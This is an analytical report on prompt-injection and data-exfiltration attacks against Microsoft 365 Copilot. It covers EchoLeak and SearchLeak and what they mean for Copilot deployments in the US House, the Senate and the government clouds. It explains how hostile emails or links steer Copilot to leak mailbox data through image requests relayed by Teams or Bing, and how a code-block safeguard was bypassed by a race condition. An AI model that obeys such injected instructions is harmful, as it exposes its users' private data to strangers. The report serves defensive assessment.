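Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, "no admin configuration or user behavior could have prevented the exploitation". But the Windows Central headline, *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, implies that some other configuration would have been safe.

Ravia presumably meant settings that would have left Copilot working normally. Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because administrators decide who gets a Copilot licence, and an employee without one could not have lost anything this way. An agency could also have blocked outside mail to employees with Copilot. Neither measure is much use to a budget officer who needs both Copilot and outside mail.

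Some settings of that kind could have limited the loss. If an administrator had removed the officer's access to files she did not need, the attacker could not have reached them either. Sensitivity labels could already encrypt a file so that Copilot could not use its text. But the attack would still have run, with her unprotected mail in the context.

To stop EchoLeak, a setting had to keep the stranger's email away from the internal data or block the request that carried the data out. No published account identifies a setting that did either in early 2025 while still letting Copilot use the officer's mail. Microsoft controlled the list of permitted image hosts and the Teams relay, so customers could change neither. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches "reportedly" introduced options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications in certain contexts. Such an option could have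 stopped EchoLeak if it covered incoming mail, but they do not name it or give a source. The current Work IQ control would also have stopped the attack, but the officer's mail would not have been searchable.

With that qualification, Ravia's claim holds up reasonably well. The claim also suited Aim, because customers who believe no setting can help have more reason to buy its guardrail.

### The evidence that nobody used the flaw

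Microsoft's spokesperson thanked Aim for reporting the issue "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted". Ravia restated this more strongly, saying that Microsoft "has confirmed that no customers were affected", but said only that Aim was not aware of any. SiliconANGLE reported that Microsoft had found no evidence of exploitation, which is a weaker claim. Confirming that no customers were affected requires a search thorough enough to have found any theft, while a company can truthfully say it found no evidence after a brief search or none.

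Other sources add little. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, marked the CVE record "Exploitation: none" on 14 June, three days after the record was published, but did not publish an investigation. Reddy and Gujral write in their timeline that press and technical analyses of 12 June confirmed that no exploitation had occurred, but they cite only Aim for this, and Aim could not see inside other organisations' accounts. They ran no experiments of their own, though they refer to coverage "in our tests" in one sentence about their table of defences.

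Microsoft was well placed to look for attacks because the Teams relay ran on its servers. If it logged complete addresses, the log of the request from the officer's browser would have contained the attacker's address and the stolen text, perhaps in encoded form. Teams presumably fetched many outside addresses for ordinary previews, so investigators would have had to pick out requests that came from Copilot's page, went to unfamiliar servers and carried unusually long text. They could also have searched stored Copilot answers for images that pointed to the relay. Microsoft has not disclosed which of these records it kept, how far back they went or whether it searched them.

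The period matters because researchers already knew most of the techniques, so Aim was not necessarily the first to find the flaw. A search that began with Aim's report in January would have missed any earlier theft. But Aim took months to find the chain, and no victim has come forward. It seems unlikely that anyone exploited the flaw before the repair, but the public evidence cannot rule it out.

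A customer would have had less evidence. Because of encryption, an agency's network log would normally have recorded the name of the Teams host but not the rest of the address. An agency that decrypted its staff's traffic for inspection could have recorded the full address, including the attacker's server and the stolen text, if its logs were detailed enough.

From 11 June, the agency could also search its mailboxes for long external emails written as guides to office subjects. If it had kept records of Copilot's use, it could then check whether the recipients had asked Copilot about those subjects. The search would have missed an email if the attacker had chosen different headings or an employee had deleted it.

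## The House of Representatives' ban on Copilot and its reversal

In June 2025, the month Aim Labs published EchoLeak, technical staff in the House of Representatives began testing Microsoft 365 Copilot. The House had banned a Microsoft product called Copilot the year before, but for a reason other than the risk of email attacks. The ban also probably covered a different product, so it is poor evidence of how the House judged that risk.

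### From limits on ChatGPT to the Copilot ban

Catherine Szpindor was then the House's Chief Administrative Officer (CAO), whose office runs the chamber's computer systems. Her notice, *Only ChatGPT Plus Chat Bot Authorized for Use with Non-Sensitive Data* (Szpindor, 2023), allowed staff to use the paid version of ChatGPT but no other language model. They could experiment with it but not make it part of their regular work, and they could paste in only text that was already public. They also had to turn on privacy settings that kept OpenAI from saving their history or feeding it back into the model. The notice is dated Friday, 23 June 2023, but Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reported it as a memo from the following Monday.

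All these conditions limited what staff gave to OpenAI. By December the CAO was discussing whether to relax the rule limiting use to "research and evaluation", according to the Committee on House Administration (2023), which oversees the CAO.

Copilot got stricter treatment. On 29 March 2024, Szpindor told offices by email that it was "unauthorized for House use" and that her office would remove it from and block it on all House Windows devices. Axios' *Scoop* on the ban quotes her explanation that the House's Office of Cybersecurity saw a threat of "leaking House data to non-House approved cloud services". Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Copilot Use Banned in House Amid AI Data Concerns* (2024) confirmed the email the same day.

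Her office also told Axios that the ban applied to "the commercial version" and that the office would evaluate a government version when Microsoft released one. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Gets Path to Return Copilot to US House Staffers* (2024) reported that on 3 April she told staff about the planned review.

### Which product each decision covered

"Commercial version" could mean the consumer chatbot or the Microsoft 365 Copilot that businesses buy. Axios called the banned product a chatbot, though it noted that paid versions also worked inside Outlook and Word. The CAO could remove the application from every Windows device, which sounds more like the chatbot. The stated reason also fits the chatbot, since anything a staffer typed into it would go to a cloud service the House had not approved. The ban may have covered both products, but the House had not yet judged the government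 version of either.

The House was still considering Copilot after the ban when officials cleared ChatGPT Pro for congressional devices in September 2024, according to the news outlet NOTUS. POPVOX, which analyses congressional spending records, cites a committee report that described the CAO's testing of "Office365 Copilot" in 2024.

House Speaker Mike Johnson announced the adoption on 17 September 2025, saying that 6,000 staffers would get "Microsoft Copilot chat". FedScoop's *House staffers will have access to Microsoft Copilot this fall* (2025) reports that the CAO told staff the same day that the agreement covered Microsoft's M365 product. These are different products. According to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House*, members and staff would get the Copilot chatbot, and a limited number of people in each office would get M365 Copilot, which can connect to their email and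 OneDrive files. The 6,000 one-year licences were almost certainly for M365 Copilot. The Senate later gave Copilot Chat to all its employees at no cost, so the House would have had little reason to ration it.

| Date | Decision | Product | Could it search a user's mail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Szpindor allows experiments with public text | ChatGPT Plus | No |
| 29 March 2024 | Szpindor bans it and blocks it on Windows devices | "Commercial" Copilot, probably the chatbot | Probably not |
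| 3 April 2024 | Szpindor promises a review | Government version of Copilot | Depends on the product |
| 17 September 2025 | Johnson announces access for members and staff | Copilot chatbot | Apparently not |
| 17 September 2025 | Johnson and the CAO announce up to 6,000 licences | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Yes |

The House banned an assistant that probably had access only to what staff typed, and then adopted a different one that could also search their mail.

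### Two ways for data to leave

The 2024 ban concerned where data goes when the product works as intended, without any attack. If a staffer pastes a draft amendment into an unapproved chatbot, the text goes to the vendor's servers. The vendor may keep it or use it to train a later model, and the House may have no contract that prevents either.

Moving to an approved cloud deals with this problem fairly well, because the House can settle by contract where the vendor stores its data and what the vendor may do with it. The House also already used Microsoft for its mail and documents. Officials thought Microsoft 365 Copilot was a natural fit and a more secure way to keep congressional work in one system, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026).

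The House announcement promised "heightened legal and data protections", a phrase that Axios quotes in connection with the Copilot chatbot but does not explain. Axios had noted in 2024 that business versions of chatbots often came with a guarantee that the vendor would not train future models on customers' data, and the phrase most likely referred to terms of this kind. A contract like that binds Microsoft but has no effect on a stranger who sends an email.

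In EchoLeak, the stolen data left through Microsoft's own Teams service. If the same attack had hit a House staffer whose mailbox, Copilot and Teams all ran in a cloud the House had approved, her data would have stayed within approved services until Teams sent it out. A reviewer who checked only where the product stored its data would have found nothing wrong.

The move to Microsoft 365 Copilot also increased what an attacker could take. When a staffer asked about a bill, Microsoft 365 Copilot could bring the office's private mail about it into the context, while the chatbot had exposed only what she pasted into the conversation. The same question could also bring in a message from outside, and EchoLeak depended on having both in the context.

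The House may still have made a reasonable trade-off. Staff were likely to paste text into unapproved chatbots every day, whereas nobody has shown that an attacker ever used EchoLeak. According to Aim, Microsoft had also finished fixing the flaw in May, so the House's testers probably never used the vulnerable version. But approving the cloud resolved only the first risk. The second needed a separate assessment of what Copilot would do with a hostile email, and the House has not published one. Neither Axios nor FedScoop mentioned EchoLeak when they reported the September announcement, three months after Aim published it.

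The House version of Copilot refuses requests to criticise a party or politician, a restriction the Post calls a major guardrail. The restriction would not block an injected instruction to copy a budget figure into a web address, because that instruction contains no political criticism.

### Who approves AI tools in the House

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) sets security duties for executive agencies, and the executive branch vets cloud services through a programme called FedRAMP. Neither binds the House, which belongs to the legislative branch, but the House can consult the executive branch's work when making its own decisions.

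Several bodies share those decisions. The 2023 notice stated that the Committee on House Administration had provisionally authorised ChatGPT Plus, and the 2024 notice relied on a finding by the Office of Cybersecurity, part of the Office of the Chief Administrative Officer (CAO). New cloud products go through a procedure named after HISPOL 17, a House security policy. The CAO's *Semiannual Report* (2026) records 26 new requests under that procedure between January and June 2026. It also refers to an "Authority to Operate", executive agencies' term for formal permission to run a system.

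The Committee on House Administration (2024) wrote that it aimed to tie its AI strategy closely to executive-branch documents, including guidance from NIST, an approach it chose itself. POPVOX Foundation's *Next Steps on New AI Rules* reproduces the relevant text of the rules the House adopted for the Congress that began in January 2025. That text calls for AI principles from an internal policy, HITPOL 8, to guide members and offices "if they choose" to use the technology.

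Members then decide how much their own staff may use AI. In *Can Congress Use AI?* (Tews, 2026), Aubrey Wilson of POPVOX Foundation, a non-profit that trains congressional staff, says that some members have banned AI from their offices while others have adopted it fully. A member can therefore keep Copilot out of their own office, but central staff decide whether to connect it to mail across the House.

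Wilson (2026), a former staffer of the committee, thinks the central reviews are too slow. She told a House appropriations subcommittee in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* that approval often takes more than a year and that some applicants never get a formal answer. She proposed a faster route for low-risk requests, including minor updates to platforms the House has already authorised, and a full review for tools that need sensitive data.

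Her proposal would probably shorten the queue, but it could miss flaws like EchoLeak. The Teams function that fetched outside addresses was an ordinary part of an established platform, and it became dangerous in combination with Copilot. A reviewer who looked at such a function by itself might well call it minor. Slow reviews do not solve this either, because Microsoft can change the product while the House is still reviewing it. The House would need to test Copilot again after approving it.

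### What House documents say about attacks by email

Neither Szpindor's 2023 notice nor the cybersecurity chapter of the CAO's 2026 report mentions prompt injection. The notice refers staff to an AI advisory group's advice on "cybersecurity" but does not describe that advice. The chapter covers phishing, firewalls, risky device settings and the risks of new AI products. The House's security staff may well know about it. Neither chamber publishes its AI policies or a list of approved tools, as Wilson complained to FedScoop, so internal guidance could discuss prompt injection at length.

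According to the CAO, the House recorded about 182 million inbound messages in the first half of 2026 and blocked about 51 million. It also removed 86,754 malicious messages after delivery, which until then were in mailboxes that Copilot might have searched. An email written as a guide to office leave would be harder to recognise as malicious than these were.

House staff are good at spotting ordinary phishing. Only 0.05 per cent clicked in the CAO's simulated campaigns, compared with an average of 6.1 per cent at other government agencies. The CAO's team was also planning warning tags to help staff identify risky messages. Neither alertness nor tags would help against a zero-click attack, because it doesn't need the recipient to click anything.

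Copilot may not have access to much of the mail that constituents send. House offices handle it in separate constituent management systems, and a dedicated platform processed more than 20 million messages from large email campaigns in the same six months. Copilot cannot retrieve messages from those systems unless the House has connected it to them. An attacker could get around this limit by writing to a staffer's own address.

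The amount of internal material that Copilot can retrieve is probably growing. The CAO's staff were working to let House and legislative branch colleagues share files through Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint, and Copilot can use any file shared with a licence holder to answer her prompts. Microsoft's sensitivity labels, which mark files so that other controls can restrict them, were still moving towards "production testing and evaluation" months after offices were first able to use Copilot.

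### Use and rules in 2026

Representative Stephanie Bice told a hearing that 150 member offices had Copilot licences by 17 December 2025, and that every member, committee, leadership and support office could get them from January (Committee on House Administration, *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, 2026). According to the Committee on House Administration, committees had to write a plan for their use of AI before getting licences. The Post reports that other offices were also supposed to have a policy. Microsoft's training for the House began in February, according to Wilson.

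In August 2026 the Post reported that staff were using roughly half of the 6,000 licences and that House officials had extended the deal, but it gave no new end date. With about 3,000 licences active, an attacker would still have many possible recipients and could email them all at once. The amount the House pays for Copilot is also unclear. POPVOX found no entry naming Copilot in House spending records up to March 2026, and the larger payments to Microsoft have only generic descriptions.

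The House has approved ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as well as Copilot, and offices buy some subscriptions themselves. POPVOX identified about $71,000 of spending on AI tools in the first quarter of 2026, three and a half times as much as a year earlier, most of it on ChatGPT. In June the CAO released what its report calls a "secure AI chatbot" to all House staff. The report does not name the product, so it may or may not be a form of Copilot.

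Like the ChatGPT notice of 2023, the current guidance for all these tools forbids staff to enter sensitive material such as constituent information, according to the Post. Staff may use a chatbot to draft a reply to a constituent, but they may not tell it who the constituent is. The guidance also forbids using chatbots to make deepfakes, take personnel decisions or finalise legislation.

This works for a chatbot that knows only what a person types. With Microsoft 365 Copilot, a caseworker can ask for a summary of the morning's mail without typing anything sensitive, and the search will add constituents' names and problems to the context. The Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation's *Unleashing Efficiency* quotes House Digital Service guidance that went further, telling offices not to give AI tools access to internal or sensitive documents. Connecting an assistant to email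 and OneDrive gives it that access. Either the House has changed this instruction, made an exception for Copilot, or left the two in conflict.

Most of the people the Post interviewed said staff often do not know the rules, and none could name a case of the House punishing a breach. One aide had exported years of text messages and all his phone contacts to a personal Claude account. The risk behind the 2024 ban therefore remains, since an approved assistant protects data only if staff use it. Better enforcement could reduce that risk, but not the risk from an attack like EchoLeak.

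The House may soon connect AI to more of its systems. In July 2026, the Committee on House Administration's *Chairwoman Bice Requests Funding for House AI Agent* (2026) announced a request to fund "My Intelligent Assistant", or Mia, an agent that would connect to data sources throughout the House and interact with its systems. Appropriators still had to approve the money. Attackers can steal data through an assistant that only answers questions, and they might also be able to make changes through one that can act in House systems.

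### The Senate's narrower version of Copilot

The Senate approved Copilot in March 2026, but reports that both chambers now use it can obscure a large difference between the two deployments. 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* reproduces the memo to Senate staff, which approves Copilot Chat. Copilot Chat runs in Microsoft's government cloud and has no access to Senate data unless a user shares it in a prompt. The memo states that Copilot does not search email, shared folders or Teams chats "on its own".

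An email like the one in EchoLeak would therefore not reach the model unless a Senate staffer pasted it into Copilot or attached it. Even then, the injected instructions could draw only on whatever else was in that conversation. The lower risk comes from the missing search rather than from the government cloud. Without that search, an aide who wants a summary of the week's mail has to supply the mail herself.

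The memo also approves ChatGPT Enterprise and Google Workspace with Gemini Chat and offers each employee a licence for one of them. It has no similar statement about whether those two can search a user's mail.

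## Copilot in the US government clouds

An agency can run Microsoft 365 Copilot in one of three environments that Microsoft maintains for US government work. These differ from the commercial service mainly in where Microsoft stores the data and which of its staff can access it. EchoLeak did not depend on either, since the attacker only had to email someone who used Copilot.

### GCC, GCC High and DoD

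Microsoft's office services began as one shared commercial cloud, in which each organisation had its own tenant, a separate account with its own users and data. Government customers later wanted guarantees about where their data was located, which law applied to it and who could reach it. In its overview of the government environments, Microsoft says it created them in response, each more isolated than the one before. The overview distinguishes data residency (where Microsoft stores and processes data) from data sovereignty (the legal, operational and staffing controls on access).

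| | GCC | GCC High | DoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical users | Federal civilian agencies, state, local and tribal governments, and their contractors | Defence agencies and contractors with controlled unclassified information | The Department of Defense and its mission partners |
| Location of data | United States | United States, with stronger isolation from the commercial cloud | United States, with the strongest isolation of the three |
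| Microsoft staff who may reach customer content | Screened personnel | Screened personnel | Screened personnel |
| Release of Microsoft 365 Copilot | 13 December 2024 | 1 December 2025 | August 2025 |
| Copilot on sale between January and May 2025? | Yes | No | No |

Controlled unclassified information is material that the government must protect even though it is not classified, such as some technical data on weapons. Microsoft designed GCC High to meet the Pentagon's Level 4 controls, according to Microsoft's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)*, while the DoD environment meets the stricter Impact Level 5. Classified work belongs in separate Secret and Top Secret clouds, which have no connection to the internet.

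The Government Community Cloud (GCC) is the closest of the three to the ordinary product. In a comparison of the environments, Microsoft calls it a "data enclave of Commercial", meaning a logically separate part of the commercial service with servers in the continental United States. GCC High is meant for customers who want more separation from commercial infrastructure.

### GCC had Copilot while EchoLeak worked

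Narloch (2024) announced the first government release in *Microsoft 365 Copilot GCC generally available starting December 13th*. At launch, Copilot in GCC could search a user's Outlook mail, Teams conversations, and SharePoint and OneDrive files, and people could use it on the web as well as in the Office apps. Aim Labs had a working attack in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May 2025. An agency that bought GCC licences at launch therefore had Copilot throughout that period. The flaw may have existed before Aim Labs found it, in which case the agency was exposed from its first licence.

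The other two environments, DoD and GCC High, did not yet have Copilot, so EchoLeak could not affect them. *New AI capabilities available for Government environments* (Carlson, 2025) announced the DoD release on 14 August, and *Microsoft 365 Copilot is now available in GCC-High* (Jones, 2025) announced the GCC High release on 1 December.

No published source shows whether EchoLeak worked in GCC. Ravia's account does not mention government environments, and Microsoft has not addressed the question publicly. The attack probably did work there, because Copilot in GCC searched the same kinds of data and Microsoft had little reason to write a different classifier or link filter for one group of customers. But government environments usually receive new releases later than commercial ones, so the GCC web page may have run an older version with a different list of permitted image hosts. Testing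 this would have required a GCC tenant. Microsoft checks that an organisation is eligible before it creates one, so Aim may not have had access to one.

If the GCC page permitted images from Microsoft's commercial Teams hosts, the attacker would not have needed a relay inside GCC. The budget officer's browser could have sent its request to a commercial Teams server, which could have passed the data on despite the separation between GCC and the commercial service.

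It is also unknown when GCC customers became safe. Microsoft warns that features reach the government clouds on a different timetable, but does not say whether security fixes do. Aim's date of May 2025 came from its dealings with Microsoft over the commercial product.

No one has published how many GCC users had a Copilot licence in those months. A customer who commented under Narloch's post still saw a "coming soon" page in May 2025, then bought ten licences and had Copilot working within minutes. The free Copilot Chat does not search the mailbox, so people who were waiting for it could not have lost mail through EchoLeak.

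### Two host names from classified clouds

Ravia copied a list of permitted image hosts from the Copilot page, and two of the names appear to belong to classified clouds. One ends in .ic.gov, which US intelligence agencies use, and the other ends in .scloud, which does not exist on the public internet. Ravia does not comment on them, but a reader could take them as a sign that Copilot, and EchoLeak with it, had reached classified networks.

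A host's presence on such a list does not show that Copilot runs in the same cloud as that host. A browser on the ordinary internet could not reach a disconnected network anyway. The list also includes a host in Microsoft's Chinese cloud.

The two names probably appear in the list because an engineer copied a block of hosts from a component that Microsoft uses in many clouds. The hosts in that block seem to store icons for Microsoft's automation tools, and most of the block appears twice. The list was probably not written for GCC High or DoD, because it has no host ending in .us, which Microsoft uses for SharePoint and Teams in those environments. It might have served GCC, whose users share many web addresses with commercial customers, but the two names are not evidence of that either.

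### The free year and what followed

Copilot became much cheaper for federal agencies three months after Aim published EchoLeak. In September 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, announced an agreement with Microsoft under its OneGov programme. Agencies with G5, a government licence that includes advanced security features, could get Microsoft 365 Copilot free for up to 12 months. GSA urged agencies to use such agreements and gave them until September 2026 to opt in to this one.

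The free year has now ended for the earliest agencies to join. Carahsoft's *Microsoft 365 Copilot, Azure Cloud Services, and Dynamics 365 Procurement*, a reseller's guide to the offer, lists a 50 per cent discount on Copilot in the second year and 25 per cent in the third. Only agencies that opted in by 30 September 2026 qualify. The terms change on the anniversary of each agency's enrolment, so one that joined in the last week before the deadline could still have free Copilot well into 2027. The offer covers GCC, GCC High and DoD but excludes the Secret and Top Secret clouds.

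Microsoft 365 G7 went on sale to GCC customers the day after the deadline. It is the government counterpart of E7, which companies had been able to buy since May, according to *Microsoft to Deliver M365 G7 for Government Users on Oct. 1* (Foley, 2026). Microsoft has promoted E7 to companies as a way to give whole teams Copilot.

There is no public count of the agencies or government employees now using Copilot. Microsoft's *Accelerating AI adoption for the US government* (2025) says that "millions" of existing G5 users could have the free year, which measures eligibility rather than use. Observer's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Offers Companies $7,500 in Credits* (2026) reports more than 30 million paid Copilot seats in July 2026, but that figure covers all of Microsoft's customers and doesn't show the government's share. Because it counts paid seats, it may also leave out the agencies' free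 licences.

This gap makes it hard to judge the government's exposure, which rises with the number of active users. Those users may eventually include people without full licences. Carahsoft advises agencies to spend the second year building Copilot agents that staff without G5 can use where possible.

### Why attackers want government mail

A theft in 2023 showed how much a foreign government might gain from officials' unclassified mail. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US body that investigated major security incidents, described it in its 2024 *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*. A group that the Board linked to China obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys and used it to forge the digital tokens that prove a user has signed in. The group entered the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including those of the Secretary of Commerce and the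 US ambassador to China. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Unclassified mail was worth this effort because officials use it for everyday business. An ambassador's messages can show what a delegation plans to ask for, and a Commerce official's can show which companies the department is about to restrict. Most of these messages contain no secret on their own, but they would be very useful to an opposing negotiator.

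EchoLeak could take only what Copilot had gathered for one answer, not the entire mailboxes that the group could read in 2023. But an EchoLeak attacker needed only to send an email, whereas the group first had to obtain one of Microsoft's keys. Copilot would also have done some of the sorting for the attacker. Officials are easy to reach because many agencies publish staff addresses, and contracting officers cannot refuse mail from companies they don't know.

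### What the separate environments protect

Microsoft has a good security case for its government clouds. Its contracts require it to keep the data in the United States, and it lets only screened staff access the data, which reduces the risk from a dishonest administrator. Microsoft also points to outside review. When the OneGov deal began, Microsoft's main cloud services were authorised at FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the federal cloud programme, and met more than 400 controls in a standard catalogue. Copilot itself had a provisional authorisation from the Department of Defense, and Microsoft expected it to reach FedRAMP High soon.

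An agency would have trouble matching this with a collection of smaller chatbots. Carlson also lists Purview, Microsoft's compliance software, among the tools that cover Copilot's data. Records of this kind can reveal a breach. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the State Department discovered the 2023 theft by checking detailed mail logs that came with its G5 licence.

If a contractor sends a hostile email to the budget officer and she works in GCC High, the email still reaches her mailbox, and Copilot may still retrieve it when she asks about leave. The model then processes it in a US data centre. No Microsoft employee looks at the text, so staff screening has no effect on the attack.

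Microsoft promises that prompts, responses and generated content "remain in the government cloud". That promise concerns how Microsoft handles the text. Microsoft could store the officer's prompt and Copilot's answer in the right data centre, and a stranger's server could still receive a figure from the answer. Nextgov's article on the GCC High release, *Microsoft makes Copilot available to secure cloud customers*, repeats the company's assurances about data centres and screened staff but does not discuss hostile mail. Readers could easily assume that "secure cloud" includes protection against hostile mail.

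Copilot's web search was off by default at launch in all three environments, and GCC administrators could not turn it on at first. Narloch says the default was meant to keep sensitive information inside the compliance boundary, the set of systems that Microsoft has committed to running under government rules. While search is off, an attacker also cannot place instructions on a web page and wait for Copilot to find them, a benefit Narloch does not mention.

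Keeping web search off would not have stopped EchoLeak, which did not use it. Agencies may also change this default. Jones tells GCC High customers that turning web search on "where appropriate" will improve Copilot's answers, which is probably true. But an agency that follows this advice also lets strangers' text enter Copilot's context from the web.

Trusted Microsoft hosts could still act as relays, though the eligibility check might help a little. Microsoft's *Office 365 GCC High and DoD* describes a validation process for new customers, so an attacker could not easily open a SharePoint site inside either environment. If the browser's list permitted only hosts within that environment, the SharePoint version of EchoLeak would have been much harder to carry out. The Teams version would not have been much harder, because the attacker did not need a site for it.

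Nobody has published the current lists of permitted image hosts for GCC High and DoD, so outsiders can only guess at their strength. The SearchLeak attack, which SC Media reported in 2026, showed that the weakness remained in the commercial product after the EchoLeak fix. That attack went through Bing, and turning off Copilot's web search does not by itself remove Bing from a browser's list of permitted hosts.

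In Microsoft's announcement, Jones lists "safeguards against prompt injection and misuse" among the protections in GCC High but gives no details. The commercial Copilot also had safeguards against prompt injection in January 2025, and EchoLeak got past them. An agency would need to know which of the GCC High safeguards are deterministic.

### New features as possible ways out

Slow releases have protected government users so far. DoD and GCC High customers escaped EchoLeak because Microsoft had not yet sold them Copilot, and researchers have time to find flaws in features that spend months in the commercial product first. That delay is shrinking, and *Continuing our momentum* (Jones, 2026) lists a large group of additions for the government clouds as of 2 April 2026.

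| Feature | GCC | GCC High | DoD | What a hostile email might gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Interpreter, which runs programs during a chat | Yes | Yes | Yes | A program that sends data out, if it can reach the internet |
| Analyst, an agent for data analysis | Yes | Yes | Yes | More tables and figures in the context |
| Researcher, an agent that gathers material in several steps | Rollout begun | To follow | To follow | Several searches of private data for one request |
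| Agent Builder, for agents that staff create and share | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Access to whatever sources staff connect |
| Connectors to other companies' systems and an agency's own | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Private data from outside Microsoft 365 |
| Image upload with text recognition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Instructions inside a picture that the user uploads |

The last column lists things to test, since no source reports an attack through any of these features in a government environment. Some features, such as connectors, mainly increase the private data that Copilot can bring into a context. Image upload gives outside instructions another way in. Code Interpreter matters more for data theft, because a program can make a web request without the browser. Microsoft runs these programs in a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to have no route to the internet. According to AIAIAI.FYI's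 *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), a documented sandbox block on outbound traffic failed in one of those attacks.

Researcher could also change the attack because it works in steps, reading some material and then deciding what to look for next. A hostile email that it read early might influence its later searches, much as Rehberger's 2024 email made Copilot look for further messages. EchoLeak's instructions could not direct Copilot's search. An agency could test whether Researcher resists this on a mailbox of invented data before giving it to staff.

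The government clouds already had some agent features before April. Carlson had announced an agent builder for GCC in August 2025, with connections to Outlook, the web and external systems. Administrators had to enable agents before staff could build them, and that step is a natural time for an agency to check where each connection can send data.

Jones writes that Microsoft considers government needs for data residency, operational isolation and restricted staff access before each release, which reduces the need for administrators to "disable features". An agency can reasonably rely on that review for those concerns, but if it worries about hostile email it should decide on each feature itself, because a program can leak data even from a correctly located server run by screened staff.

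The next group of features lets Copilot take actions as well as answer questions. *GCC High Microsoft 365 Roadmap Updates*, a copy of Microsoft's release plans, lists a feature scheduled for June 2026 that lets agents in GCC High and DoD call external systems and retrieve or update data. An agent could use such a connection to create a record or submit a request. If the agent also reads outside mail, a contractor's message might lead it to send an internal figure through an approved connection, without needing an image or a browser. The message might also lead it to change a record, which EchoLeak could not do.

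## Copilot attacks of 2026 that need a click or a document

Between June and August 2026, researchers published three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that depended on the victim doing something. SearchLeak required the victim to click a link, ChatMate required them to upload a file, and an attack on Word by the data scientist Håkon Måløy required them to write with Copilot while a hostile document was among its sources. An alert employee therefore had some chance of avoiding each attack, unlike with EchoLeak. But these attacks could do things that EchoLeak could not, such as choosing what Copilot searched for or changing the figures in a report.

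| | SearchLeak | ChatMate | Måløy's Word attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the instructions were | In a link to a Microsoft page | In a Word file | In a Word file |
| What the victim did | Clicked the link | Uploaded the file to Copilot | Drafted or edited a document with Copilot |
| How data left | In an image request that Bing passed on | Through the server beneath Copilot's sandbox | No data left |
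| CVE number | CVE-2026-42824 | CVE-2026-32193 | None found |
| Reported to Microsoft | No date given | 10 February 2026 | 6 March 2026 |
| Repaired | By 4 June 2026 | 19 March and mid-April 2026 | Still worked on 28 July 2026 |

### SearchLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot has a page for searching an organisation's mail, meetings and files. A link to the page can include a question, so that the search starts when the page opens. Taler (2026) explains in *SearchLeak*, written for the security company Varonis, that Copilot treated the text in the link as instructions to follow. An attacker could put instructions in a link and send it by email, Teams or WhatsApp. Anyone who clicked the link gave Copilot those instructions from their own account.

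A SearchLeak link made Copilot search the budget officer's mailbox for whatever the attacker wanted as soon as she clicked it, whereas EchoLeak depended on her own questions. Login codes and password-reset links often stay valid for several minutes, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. An attacker could have requested a reset for one of her accounts and then sent her the SearchLeak link, hoping she would click before the reset link expired.

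The instructions also arrived where Copilot expects the user's own question. Labelling emails and documents as outside text would not have helped, because the attack needed no hostile email or document in the context.

The data left through an image, as it had in EchoLeak. Copilot's page had a safeguard that put the answer inside a code block, so that the browser would display any image code as text instead of loading the picture. But Copilot applied the safeguard only after finishing the answer, and the page displayed the answer as the model wrote it. The browser therefore briefly had live image code and requested the image. Taler calls this a race condition, meaning that the result depends on which of two processes happens first. EchoLeak had instead used forms of link that the link filter missed.

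The Content Security Policy still applied, but it permitted every host under Bing's domain. Bing lets people search by image by supplying a picture's web address, which Bing's servers fetch to analyse the picture. The attack used an image request to Bing that contained the attacker's address with the stolen text added. Bing's server then contacted that address, relaying the text to the attacker as Teams had in EchoLeak.

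Microsoft had reason to look for this problem because Bing was on the list Ravia published in June 2025. Microsoft apparently dealt with the relays Aim Labs had reported but left at least one other in place.

In his demonstration, Taler took the subject line of one email, which contained a security code. The headline about draining an inbox overstates what he showed. He says an attacker could also have taken message text, meeting notes and files from SharePoint and OneDrive, which is plausible because Copilot searched with the victim's permissions. But a web address can hold only a limited amount of text, so taking a long report would have required several requests or a summary.

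Ordinary phishing training would have helped little, because it teaches staff to check where a link leads, and this one led to a real Microsoft page. Taler advises users to look for long, encoded text in Microsoft 365 links, but a budget officer who receives shared documents all day probably sees many links like that. He also advises them to report it if Copilot starts searching mail without being asked, but the data could already have left by the time the officer noticed.

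Microsoft's advisory of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the flaw critical and describes it as fully mitigated, with nothing for customers to do. It records no exploitation and does not identify which of the three weaknesses Microsoft repaired. According to Taler, the attack needed all three, so repairing any one would have stopped it. One of the ReLeak attacks used Bing again in December, so some route through Bing had stayed open.

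Microsoft and the NVD scored the flaw's severity differently because only Microsoft counted the click as user interaction. Microsoft gave it 6.5 out of 10 and the NVD gave it 7.5, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. A vulnerability tracker's change log, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), shows the NVD adding its own grades on 8 June, although The Next Web says that the two scores agree. Press coverage began a week after the NVD added its grades, so its analysts may not have had Taler's description of the attack.

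Microsoft was right to count the click when it scored SearchLeak, but the score still looks low. Microsoft rated the scope as unchanged, although it had rated EchoLeak's scope as changed for a similar theft from the same services. If only that rating were different, SearchLeak would score 7.4.

Reprompt and CoSnitch are easy to confuse with these attacks, but they target the consumer Copilot, not the assistant that agencies license. Taler had used the same kind of link in Reprompt, which worked only against Copilot Personal, according to *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot*. Microsoft fixed the flaw in January 2026.

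### ChatMate

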